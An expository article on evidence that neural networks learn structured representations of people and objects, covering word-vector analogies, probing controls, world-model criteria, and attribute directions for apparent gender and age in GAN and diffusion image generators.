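# Evidence that neural networks learn structured representations of people and objects

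## What it means for a network to represent people and objects

An artificial neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes a number on to the next layer. Training gradually changes the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones, such as the next word of a text, the label of a photograph, or a photorealistic image. Nobody specifies what the numbers in the layers between should stand for. Since the 1980s, researchers have found numbers in those layers that vary with properties of the things in the data, such as a person's age or an object's position. In the loosest sense, a network represents a property if some internal pattern of numbers varies with it in a regular way. Much of the dispute about what networks learn is over which stronger claims are justified, and by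 what evidence.

### Hinton's family-tree network

An early example is still one of the easiest to follow, because the network was small enough to inspect by eye. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on an English and an Italian family tree, each with twelve people. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Together they yield 104 facts of the form "person, relationship, person", using twelve relationships (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew, niece). Given the first person and the relationship, the network had to produce the second person. For "Colin, has-aunt", it had to switch on two output units, because Colin has two aunts.

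The input represented each person by one active unit out of 24, and each relationship by one active unit out of 12. This format makes every pair of people equally similar, and nothing in it marks Colin as English or young. The signal for the person then passed through a layer of only six units before it was combined with the signal for the relationship, which had its own six units. Hinton trained the network by back-propagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it accordingly. He ran 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the facts and kept four back.

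He then inspected the weights into the six person units. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so counterparts in the two trees received similar codes and the network could store much of both families' structure once. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation. Unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. These features help the network store the facts compactly because one rule, such as that a husband and wife belong to the same generation, applies to many separate facts.

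None of the six units representing the first person encoded that person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. His explanation was that each of the twelve relationship terms already fixes the sex of the second person (an aunt is always a woman), so the first person's sex doesn't help predict the answer. One of the six relationship units only predicted the sex of the answer. If the list had included a term such as "spouse", the first person's sex would have mattered, and Hinton expected there would have been more pressure to encode it. The properties a network encodes depend on its training task, and they may not include ones that seem basic to a human observer.

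Hinton kept four facts out of training, and the network answered all four correctly in one run and three in another. The test is very small, but it carries some weight. Each test person had occurred in training only with other answers, so a method that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would do badly. Hinton also found a way to avoid the question of whether such a network really understands what "old" means, which is to list the people for whom a unit is active. The unit then divides the people into two groups, and in a good code these divisions help to state the regularities of the domain.

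### Directions in latent space

Later networks have hundreds or thousands of units in a layer, and a property rarely has its own unit. Researchers therefore treat the numbers in a layer as the coordinates of a point, or vector. A *generator* is a network that turns a vector into an image, and an *encoder* is a network that turns an image or text into a vector. A *latent space* is the space of a network's internal vectors or of the vectors a generator starts from, and a point in it is a *latent code*. An *attribute* is any property of the thing shown or described, such as apparent gender, apparent age, pose, position or depth.

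An *attribute direction* is a vector v along which one attribute changes. Starting from a code z, the codes z + v, z + 2v and z + 3v should give, for example, the same face at increasing apparent ages. Often something else changes too, such as glasses appearing as the face ages. Attributes whose directions overlap in this way are *entangled*, and those that can change separately are *disentangled*. If g and a are unit vectors for gender and age, their dot product g · a measures the overlap. When g · z and a · z are the gender and age readings for a code z, a step of size s along g changes the age reading by s(g · a), so the age reading stays the same only if the directions are perpendicular. If g · a is 0.5, moving two units along g raises the age reading by one unit.

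The best-known attribute direction comes from word vectors, lists of numbers that a network learns for each word while it predicts text. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) assumed that all pairs of words with a given relation differ by the same offset. To complete "man is to woman as king is to what?", they took the vector for king, subtracted man, added woman and looked for the nearest word, which was queen. On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", their best vectors gave the right word almost 40% of the time, compared with a small fraction of 1% for guessing. Later work on image generators applied the same arithmetic to faces.

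The usual procedure weakens this evidence because it excludes the words of the question from the possible answers, as Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) mention in a parenthesis in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed those words as answers and tested a standard set of analogies. In 93% of cases, the nearest word was the one to which he had added the offset ("king" in the example), and in another 5% it was the word at the far end of the offset ("woman"). He also tried a baseline that ignores the offset and returns the nearest neighbour of the third word. This was right for 70% of plurals, since "bananas" already lies close to "banana". The full method beat his baselines in every category, so the offsets hold some information, but often much less than the accuracy suggests.

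Excluding the input words matters most when analogies are used to expose social bias, because it rules out the answer "doctor" to the question "man is to doctor as woman is to what?". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) argue in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that such choices exaggerated some biases in word vectors and perhaps hid others. The offset between "man" and "woman" also may not always carry gender. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020), the top answer to "man is to apple as woman is to what?" is "apples". Some networks do have constant offsets. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested small networks that copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. They left the input items among the candidates, and the arithmetic still found the right sequence 99.2% of the time. However, those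 networks worked on an artificial task with a rigid structure that word vectors lack.

### Reading out, intervening and comparing distances

To read an attribute out of a network, researchers start with items whose attribute is known. They run each item through the network, record its internal vector, and fit a small model, called a *probe*, to predict the attribute from the vector. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. Researchers then score the probe on items not used to fit it. A simpler method, the difference of class means, averages the vectors in each class and subtracts one average from the other to get the attribute direction.

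An example with five invented faces shows how far the two can differ. Each face has two coordinates, x and y, in a latent space. Faces A to D are for fitting, and face E is for testing.

| Face | Code (x, y) | Apparent age | Difference of means: 3x + y, older if above 12 | Linear probe: x − y, older if above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | older | 13 | 3 |
| B | (6, 3) | older | 21 | 3 |
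| C | (1, 0) | younger | 3 | 1 |
| D | (3, 2) | younger | 11 | 1 |
| E | (5, 4) | younger | 19 | 1 |

The older faces A and B average (5, 2) and the younger faces C and D average (2, 1), so the difference of means is (3, 1). The point halfway between the averages gives the boundary of 12. This rule sorts the four fitted faces correctly but gets E wrong. A linear probe finds the direction (1, −1), which separates the groups without error and also gets E right. The probe gives y a negative weight, even though older faces have higher values of y on average, because subtracting y removes variation unrelated to age. A probe's weights therefore show how to read an attribute off the code, but they are a poor guide to what changes in the code when the attribute changes. The difference of means may work better for editing faces.

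A good probe score on new items shows that a simple function can extract information about the attribute from the network's activations. It doesn't show whether the network uses that information. For example, a layer might encode age in one group of units while all later layers take input only from another group.

To settle that, an experimenter has to change the representation and see how the output changes. The experimenter stops the computation at a chosen layer, adds a multiple of the attribute direction to the vector or sets the vector's component along that direction to a chosen value, and lets the remaining layers run. Increasing the age attribute, for example, should make the face in the output look older and ideally change nothing else about it. The experimenter compares this with the effect of a change of the same size in a random direction. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network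 to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Human labellers judged the network's text to be negative when that unit was fixed at zero and positive when it was fixed at one.

A successful intervention of this kind shows that the later layers respond to the direction. It does not prove that they rely on it in normal operation, because a large change can move the vector somewhere no real input would put it. A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because several layers can write and read the same information in transformers, the architecture of current language models. Li and colleagues point out that an intervention may then have to change several layers at once to work.

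*Representational similarity analysis* compares two systems without using an attribute direction. Researchers compute the distance between a network's vectors for every pair of items in a set and put the distances in a table. They make the same table for another system, such as a second network, recordings from a brain, or people's ratings of how different two items look, and then correlate the two tables. Because the method compares only distances, the systems can have different numbers of units, and individual units don't have to match.

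However, the result depends on all the differences between the items. Among faces A to D, the closest pair is A and D, at a distance of 1.41, although A looks older and D younger. The two older faces are 2.83 apart, and so are the two younger ones. If a rater judged by age alone, giving 0 to pairs of the same age group and 1 to mixed pairs, the correlation between the rater's table and the network's would be only about 0.20, even though a linear probe can read age perfectly from the same space. Conversely, two systems can agree well because both respond to some gross difference between the items, such as brightness, that the experimenter did not have in mind. Like a probe, the comparison does not show whether the network uses the structure it finds.

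### Controls on a probe score

A high score may reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the network represents. If the internal vector preserves everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training examples can learn any task from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect on ELMo, a network that turns the words of a sentence into vectors. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech out of 45 classes. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random class that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Since the classes are arbitrary, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's class.

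A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe did slightly better on parts of speech, but it also memorised nearly all of the control task's random classes, so its score is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on parts of speech. Even the linear probe could learn a good part of the random classes, so using a linear probe does not guarantee that a high score reflects ELMo rather than memorisation.

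Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks most informative. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which would help a probe to memorise.

The *random-weight baseline* helps researchers avoid crediting training with information that a probe could read from an untrained network. They fit the same kind of probe to the same architecture before training, while its weights are still random. Random layers scramble their input but preserve some of its information, and a probe can often read a good deal from them. Only the margin over this baseline can come from training. However, the baseline does not show which features of the input carry the attribute. A trained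 network may beat it merely by making a trivial cue, such as background colour, easier to read.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to measure such cues directly. The *floor* is the score that a stated set of simple input features reaches on the same prediction without the network. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. For a numerical attribute T, scores usually take the form R², the share of the variation in T that the predictions account for. If O stands for the simple features, the floor is 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T), where the fraction is the share of variation in T that remains once O is known. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. A probe's score then becomes

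U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose a probe on a face encoder predicts apparent age with an R² of 0.60. A predictor that uses only the picture's average colour and sharpness reaches 0.40, and the best predictor that uses the whole picture reaches 0.90. Then U = (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.40, so the probe has recovered two fifths of the predictable variance that colour and sharpness miss. If colour and sharpness gave only 0.10, the same probe result would give U = 0.63.

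Raw probing scores can differ widely even when a network recovers similar shares of the range above a simple baseline. Garg probed scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, for how precisely a gene's activity can be estimated. The raw scores were 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Measurement depth alone, a simple technical feature, gave 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second, and the network recovered 57% and 52% of the remaining range.

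U is only as reliable as its floor and ceiling. Except in artificial tasks, both have to be estimated, and setting either too low makes the network look better than it is. Where the ceiling can't be estimated, as for most published probes of language models, Garg sets it to 1, which can only lower U. The floor depends on which features the experimenter counts as simple. If a probe scores below the floor, its score gives no evidence that the network represents anything beyond those features. When the floor and ceiling are close together, no probe can provide much evidence. U also doesn't measure whether the network uses the information that a probe can read from it.

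### Criteria for a world model

A *world model* here means an internal representation of the state of whatever produces the data, which the network uses to compute its output. Li and colleagues turn this idea into conditions that experiments can check, using a robot vacuum cleaner as an example. The world is a living room. A camera turns it into an image, the network's early layers turn the image into an internal vector, and the later layers turn that vector into motor commands. The candidate world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains this model if a simple function, typically a linear probe, maps the internal vector to the same position that a person looking at the room would mark on the plan.

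The function must be simple because, if any function were allowed, one could compute whatever one liked from the internal vector and call the result a model. Li and colleagues therefore fix the class of permitted functions in advance, and they ask that a person be able to describe the step from the real room to the floor plan. They also look only at internals. A program that stores the right continuation for every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe would predict the board perfectly, but they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game.

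Further conditions exclude models that are present for uninteresting reasons. A world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function can read it straight from the input. For example, simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of gender and of countries and their capitals, so the network may have contributed little to a gender direction in word vectors derived from such counts. Li and colleagues add that, for many physical systems, a long enough series of measurements of a single quantity already contains a smoothly distorted copy of the system's full state, so a network given that series already has the state in its input.

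A model counts as *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output. A network trained to state people's ages will represent age in its last layers, but that representation isn't emergent because the output also gives the age. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

The model is *causal* if its state determines some aspect of the network's output, and causally complete if it determines the whole output. The unit for positive and negative reviews is causal but not causally complete, since it determines the tone of the text but not the next character. A model may also be *local*, meaning that it is valid only for some range of inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most we can hope for in general-purpose systems.

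The condition on learning is hard to apply to Hinton's network. Each person enters as a single active unit, so a linear function of the input can assign any number to each of the 24 people, including their generation. By the letter of the definition, then, the network did not learn the generation code. Yet a probe fitted to the raw input for twenty of the people would have no basis for predicting the generation of the other four, while unit 2 places all 24 on one scale. For inputs of very different sizes, Li and colleagues suggest a comparison with a random function, similar to the random-weight baseline. Six random numbers per person would hardly ever let a linear probe sort 24 people by generation, so the code passes by this standard. The verdict can therefore depend on whether a probe has to predict people or objects that were left out when it was fitted.

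Hinton's design provides partial evidence of causality. The later layers receive information about the first person only through the six units, so the six together must affect the output. Hinton did not test whether changing unit 2 alone would shift the answers to another generation, and he based his account of what the unit does on its weights.

Li and colleagues expect real networks to satisfy their equations only approximately, so a network could fit while mixing a usable representation with brittle rules of thumb. A network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, for example, has a usable representation of the board but also relies on such rules. The definition Li and colleagues give covers the present state of the world but not the effects of actions, which reinforcement learning researchers normally include in a world model. A robot's network could meet every condition by encoding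 the robot's current position, even if it encoded nothing about where the robot would be after a left turn.

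## Gender, age and other face attributes in image generators

Image generators trained on photographs of faces allow a direct test of attribute directions, because an experimenter can change a latent code and look at the resulting face. Generated faces don't belong to real people, so "gender" and "age" here mean the apparent gender and age that a viewer, or a classifier trained on viewers' labels, would report.

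### From a random code to a face

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a random latent code into an image, and the discriminator outputs the probability that a given image is a real photograph rather than a generated one. Creswell, White and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, compare the two to an art forger and an art expert. The generator has no access to the real photographs and learns only from the error signal that reaches it through the discriminator.

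If D(x) is the discriminator's output for an image x, and G(z) is the image that the generator makes from a code z, training depends on the quantity

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first average is over real photographs and the second is over random codes. Training changes the discriminator's weights to raise V and the generator's weights to lower it. If the generated images had the same distribution as the photographs, the best possible discriminator would output 0.5 for every image.

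Training pushes the generator to reproduce the range of faces in the photographs and how often attributes occur together, even though V has no term for gender, age or glasses. A generator that drew only young faces would be easy to beat, because the discriminator could treat every older face as real. If most people with glasses in the photographs are older men, a good generator will draw glasses mostly on older men.

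In the face generators discussed below, a code typically has 512 numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first layer turns the code into a small grid of features, and later layers enlarge and refine the grid until it is an image. The same code always gives the same face. The codes have no connection with faces before training, so a generator acquires a direction for age only through training, and another generator could have a quite different one.

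Li and colleagues require that a learned model not be readable directly from the input. This condition is awkward to apply to image generators because the code is the input. The numbers in the code are random noise, and they correspond to age only because of training.

### Face arithmetic and attribute vectors

The first face experiments used the same kind of arithmetic as earlier work on word vectors. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) trained a GAN on about 350,000 face crops from web image searches. The GAN generated each image from a code of 100 numbers. They took codes that produced a man with glasses, subtracted codes for a man without glasses and added codes for a woman without glasses. The resulting code produced a woman with glasses (*Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders*,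 2021).

The results were unstable when Radford and colleagues used a single face for each of the three concepts, but became consistent when they averaged the codes of three faces per concept. This is probably because any two faces differ in many ways. Subtracting the code for one man without glasses from the code for one man with glasses leaves the glasses, as well as any differences in hair, lighting and head angle. If those other differences are unrelated from face to face, averaging three codes cuts their variance to a third and keeps whatever the three faces share.

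They also built a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right. Adding steps along this vector to random latent codes turned the heads of new faces. As a baseline, they did the glasses arithmetic directly on the pixels, which produced a noisy overlap of misaligned faces. The arithmetic thus worked in the generator's latent space but not on raw images.

Face arithmetic avoids the main weakness of word analogies, the exclusion of some candidate answers, because a face generator draws an image directly from the new code instead of choosing from a list. However, the evidence consists of selected pictures, and Radford and colleagues did not report how often the arithmetic failed.

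Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, used a labelled dataset instead of a handful of examples. The dataset, CelebA, contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "eyeglasses", "bangs" and "male". Their network combined a GAN with an encoder, so it could turn a real photograph into a code and the code back into an image. They trained it without the labels. Afterwards, they computed a vector for each attribute by subtracting the average code of images without the label from the average code of images with it.

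Adding the vector for bangs gave a face bangs that matched its own hair in colour and texture, so the vector wasn't just pasting in a fixed patch. But adding the vector for "man" tended to add a moustache too. Moustaches are more common among men than women in CelebA, and the vector is the difference between the averages of the two groups, so it includes every feature that differs between them on average. Larsen and colleagues expected the same problem with other pairs of attributes, such as heavy makeup and lipstick.

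### InterFaceGAN

*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) turned these observations into a model that makes measurable predictions. Its method, InterFaceGAN, assumes that every yes-or-no attribute has a *hyperplane* in latent space, a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) that separates all the codes for one answer from all the codes for the other.

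Let n be the vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary. The dot product n · z then gives the distance of a code z from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Shen and colleagues further assume that the strength of the attribute in the image is proportional to this distance, so that score = λ(n · z) for some positive number λ. If so, the edit

z + αn

changes the score by λα for every face. A positive α makes the face look older, for example, and a negative α makes it look younger.

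To find n, Shen and colleagues needed labeled codes. They trained a separate classifier on CelebA's labels to score faces for smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. The classifier also located five points on each face, from which they computed whether the head pointed left or right. They then generated 500,000 faces from random codes with PGGAN, a GAN trained on high-resolution CelebA images, and scored them all. They needed so many partly because PGGAN very rarely produces faces with glasses. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, fitted a linear classifier to the codes of 70% of them, and tested it on the other 6,000.

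| Attribute | Accuracy on 6,000 confident faces | Accuracy on 480,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

The two columns differ so much because the confident faces come from the top and bottom 2% of the scores. Most random faces lie between these extremes, where a small error in the linear reading puts a face on the wrong side. The labels are also worse there, and Shen and colleagues left out the middle because the labelling classifier is unreliable on ambiguous faces, such as those of middle-aged people.

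A single imperfect linear relation can produce a gap this large. If the gender score and the reading n · z both followed normal distributions, with a correlation of 0.88 and half the faces on each side of the boundary, the reading would agree with the label for 84% of all faces and for nearly all of the top and bottom 2%. The high figures therefore show that clear cases separate well, but not that a flat boundary divides all faces cleanly, which the strict form of the assumption requires.

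The accuracy on random samples also needs to be compared with the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, but Shen and colleagues don't report how common each answer is. Glasses are very rare in this generator's output, so always answering "no glasses" might well beat 80.1%. The eyeglasses direction could still be good, because a classifier fitted to equal numbers of faces with and without glasses may put its boundary in the wrong place for a rare attribute.

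Editing is the stronger test because it checks whether moving a code along a direction changes the image as predicted. In the published examples, moving codes either way along the five directions changed pose, smile, apparent age, apparent gender and glasses. Pose changed continuously, although the classifier had learned only to tell left from right. Shen and colleagues also labelled 4,000 badly drawn faces by hand and found a direction for image quality, which they used to repair some of the defects. A linear direction is thus easy to find even for a property that has little to do with people, so finding one for gender is a little less remarkable.

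### Overlapping directions

InterFaceGAN also predicts how strongly two attributes should correlate across generated faces. Random codes spread equally in all directions, so if scores were exactly proportional to n · z, the correlation would equal the dot product of the two attributes' directions, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. Shen and colleagues tested this by measuring both the correlations and the cosines.

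| Pair of attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Pose and age | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Pose and gender | −0.05 | −0.02 |

The columns agree closely, which is good evidence that the linear model is approximately right. Gender, age and eyeglasses are entangled, while pose is nearly independent of the other attributes. Shen and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses.

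The overlap has visible effects. In their coding, positive gender means male and positive age means older. A step of 3 along the age direction changes the gender reading by 3 × 0.49 = 1.47, so faces tend to look more masculine as they age. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues subtract from the age direction the part that lies along gender:

n(age) − 0.49 n(gender).

The dot product of this vector with the gender direction is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0, so moving along it leaves the gender reading unchanged. Its length is √(1 − 0.49²) = 0.87, and dividing by that length gives a direction of length 1 again:

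1.15 n(age) − 0.56 n(gender).

A step of 3 along the new direction leaves the gender reading unchanged and raises the age reading by 2.61. Raising the age reading by 3 takes a step of 3.44. The correction also removes most of the side effect on glasses. The original step of 3 raised the eyeglasses reading by 3 × 0.38 = 1.14, and the corrected one raises it by about 0.43, because much of the overlap between age and glasses comes from the overlap each has with gender.

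Shen and colleagues call this *conditional manipulation*. In their examples, it let them age a face without making it more masculine, and add glasses without changing age or gender. Random codes produce faces that follow the correlations in the training photographs, but suitably chosen codes can produce combinations of attributes that are rarer in those photographs.

The calculation guarantees only that the linear score for gender stays constant. The face may still come out looking more or less masculine if the score doesn't closely match how masculine faces look, so viewers or a classifier have to check the result.

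### Large steps and StyleGAN's second latent space

Moving a code a short way across the gender boundary usually leaves the person recognisable, but when Shen and colleagues kept moving it in the same direction, the face eventually stopped resembling the original. They put the limit at a distance of about 5 from the boundary. For random codes, the signed distance n · z follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so fewer than one code in a million lies beyond that limit, and the generator was trained on almost none of them. The linear model is therefore local in Li and colleagues' sense, meaning that it describes the generator's behaviour for the codes it normally receives.

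StyleGAN is a GAN with two latent spaces, Z and W. A small eight-layer network turns a random code z from Z into a vector w in W, which controls every layer of the network that draws the image. Codes in Z must follow the normal distribution the experimenter draws them from, whereas vectors in W can take whatever distribution suits the data. Shen and colleagues found attributes less entangled in W, as did StyleGAN's developers. Moving a long way in the direction that ages a face also worked better in W than in Z.

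In both spaces, making a face older could add glasses. In Z, subtracting the eyeglasses direction from the age direction solved the problem. In W, the two directions were already nearly perpendicular, so the subtraction had almost no effect and making a face older could still add glasses. Shen and colleagues conclude that StyleGAN had learned age and glasses together as one "style".

This is possible because the direction used to read an attribute off a vector can differ from the change in the vector that goes with the attribute, as with the five invented faces earlier. In W, the reading for glasses stays nearly constant while glasses appear on the face, so the reading doesn't account for everything the generator does.

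Projection sometimes works in W. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues used it in the corresponding space of StyleGAN2, a later version trained on a different set of photographs (*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, 2020). At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The change in gender was much less apparent after they made the hair-length direction perpendicular to the directions for the other attributes. Researchers have to test each pair of attributes to find out whether projection can separate them.

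### Perceived labels and inherited correlations

InterFaceGAN gets its labels from a classifier trained to imitate people's two-option judgements of photographs. A "gender" direction found with these labels therefore can't represent anyone's gender identity. Balakrishnan and colleagues say explicitly that by the gender of a synthetic face they mean what a casual observer would report, much as observers call the Venus de Milo female although it is a block of marble.

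They also tested whether the structure depends on binary labels or a classifier. They had people rate 5,000 generated faces, with five raters for each attribute of each face. They avoided classifier labels because a classifier that has learned to associate short hair with men would pass that association on to the directions. Gender had five steps between male and female, and age had six groups from children to senior citizens. The raters agreed well, with a median standard deviation of around a tenth of the scale for most attributes. Linear models fitted to these graded ratings gave usable directions for age, gender, skin colour and hair length, so neither binary labels nor a classifier is essential.

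The faces that Balakrishnan and colleagues generated still didn't always come out as intended. In one set, people labelled a face male although the generator's settings should have made it female. So the researchers had people rate every edited image again and treated those ratings as the truth. They discarded faces near the middle of the gender scale and others that were ambiguous or looked fake, keeping 5,713 of 8,000. Their results, like InterFaceGAN's, therefore give the most evidence about faces that viewers find easy to classify.

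The objection that attribute directions copy correlations in the training photographs is largely correct. Those correlations produced Larsen's moustaches and the overlap between age, gender and glasses. Beards and makeup in Balakrishnan's images remained strongly associated with gender even after the hair-length correction. But a network trained to reproduce a distribution of photographs should also reproduce its correlations, so they aren't evidence that the network lacks a representation of gender. It is harder to tell whether that representation is more than a combination of correlated features such as hair, makeup and beard. Projection shows that some of these features can vary separately. It can't isolate a gender that remains once every visible cue is fixed, and it is doubtful that apparent gender includes anything beyond those cues.

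### Directions found without labels

Another objection is that the concept comes from the classifier that labelled the images, not from the generator. This can't be entirely right, because a linear classifier could not predict labels for unseen codes unless the generator tied the codes to the attribute systematically. But the quality direction shows that experimenters can find a direction for many properties if they have the right labels, so the labels may have singled out gender from a huge number of properties that could be read from the codes equally well.

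Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) tested this without labels in *GANSpace*. They drew random codes for StyleGAN2, converted them into W and applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Doing the same in Z would be pointless, because codes there vary equally in every direction.

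In a generator trained on faces, the first component controlled apparent gender fairly cleanly. The second mixed head rotation with gender, although applying it only to the first three layers gave a purer rotation. Gender was thus the largest single source of variation in W, even though no faces had been labelled. In a generator of cats, fixing the first eight components and randomising the other 504 kept the pose and camera angle roughly constant while the cat and its background changed. Fixing eight random directions instead preserved almost nothing.

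Shen and Zhou (2020) went further in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* and also did without generated samples. Their method, SeFa, uses only the weights of the first layer that receives the code z. This layer computes Az + b, where A is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector. Moving the code by αn changes the result by αAn, whatever the face. SeFa therefore finds the directions n of length 1 for which An is longest, which are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA. The calculation takes less than a second. *OptGAN* (2022) explains that GANSpace applies principal component analysis to the codes, while SeFa does approximately the same to the weights.

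To compare SeFa with InterFaceGAN, Shen and Zhou edited 2,000 faces along each direction and measured how much a classifier's scores changed.

| Direction | Method | Gender score | Age score | Eyeglasses score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | InterFaceGAN | +0.59 | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| Gender | SeFa | +0.55 | +0.46 | +0.09 |
| Age | InterFaceGAN | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.08 |
| Age | SeFa | −0.25 | +0.34 | +0.10 |
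| Eyeglasses | InterFaceGAN | +0.37 | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Eyeglasses | SeFa | +0.55 | +0.46 | +0.09 |

Compared with the gender direction found with labels, SeFa's changes gender almost as much but age more than twice as much. Labels thus help to separate attributes that vary together. SeFa found no separate direction for eyeglasses, and its numbers for eyeglasses are identical to those for gender, although Shen and Zhou write in their text that age and eyeglasses share a direction. They explain that glasses change too little of the image to rank among the largest variations. The eyeglasses direction found with labels also affects gender. Without projection, it raised the gender score more than the eyeglasses score.

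These results answer the objection for gender, age and pose, which stand out as large variations without any labels. Finding a direction for eyeglasses depended more on labels. A person still has to look at each unlabelled direction and name it, and "gender" may not be an accurate name for what changes. In GANSpace, the masculine extreme of the gender control also seemed to place the subject in front of a microphone.

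Härkönen and colleagues also found combinations of attributes that the generator did not produce. Their wrinkle control aged adults but had no significant effect on a child's face. Makeup controls did little or nothing to male faces, and no setting produced a "masculine child". Independent controls for gender and age should allow every combination, so the generator's attributes are more like directions that work only in the regions of latent space where the training photographs supplied examples.

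### Face attributes in diffusion models

*Diffusion models*, which have overtaken GANs in image quality, start from pure noise and remove a little at each step until an image is left. They use a network called the denoiser, which is trained to predict the noise that has been added to photographs. The starting noise has as many numbers as the image, and no compact code controls the result, so it was unclear where to look for attribute directions.

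*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) summarises and extends findings by Kwon, Jeong and Uh. The denoiser in a diffusion model is usually a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid of features and then enlarges it again. The activations at the narrowest point, collected over all denoising steps, form the *h-space*. Kwon and colleagues found that adding a given vector in this space had the same effect on different images, that a larger vector had a stronger effect, and that vectors for different attributes could be added together.

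Haas and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the h-space of a diffusion model trained on CelebA. As in GANSpace, the leading components included controls for pose, gender, age and smile, found without labels. The team compared the two strongest components with random directions of the same length. These random directions changed the image only slightly at small scales and degraded it at larger ones, although the comparison used example images rather than measured success rates. When the team swapped the h-space activations of two faces during generation, gender and other high-level features switched between the faces, while the backgrounds stayed in place. Part of the image's content bypasses h-space through direct connections between the shrinking and enlarging halves of the U-Net, so h-space does not encode the whole image.

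Papers disagree somewhat over how to make these edits. At each step, the model combines two terms, a prediction of the finished image and a term that points back towards the current noisy image. Kwon's method, as described in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), uses the changed activations only for the prediction and the original activations for the other term. Haas and colleagues used the changed activations for both terms and still obtained edits, though weaker ones. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) reports that changing both has a negligible effect. In normal operation both terms come from the same activations, so an edit that works only when the activations differ is better evidence of what the later layers can respond to than of what they ordinarily do.

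*Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes attribute directions in the weights of many separate models. The researchers fine-tuned one text-to-image diffusion model to make about 65,000 variants, each of which drew one particular synthetic person. Each variant differed from the original in about 100,000 numbers. The researchers reduced these to 1,000 principal components and fitted linear classifiers to them using CelebA's labels. Adding the resulting gender direction to a variant's weights gave a new model that drew the edited person in any number of new images.

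These edits preserved identity better than the alternatives, but the margin for gender was modest. On a measure of whether the person remained recognisable, the gender edit scored 0.45, compared with 0.39 for asking for the change in the text prompt and 0.33 for another method of editing weights. An edit to the eyes scored 0.72. This result also differs from the others in this section because it concerns a direction across 65,000 sets of weights. That direction describes how fine-tuning on different people changes a network, and no single network has to contain it in its activations.

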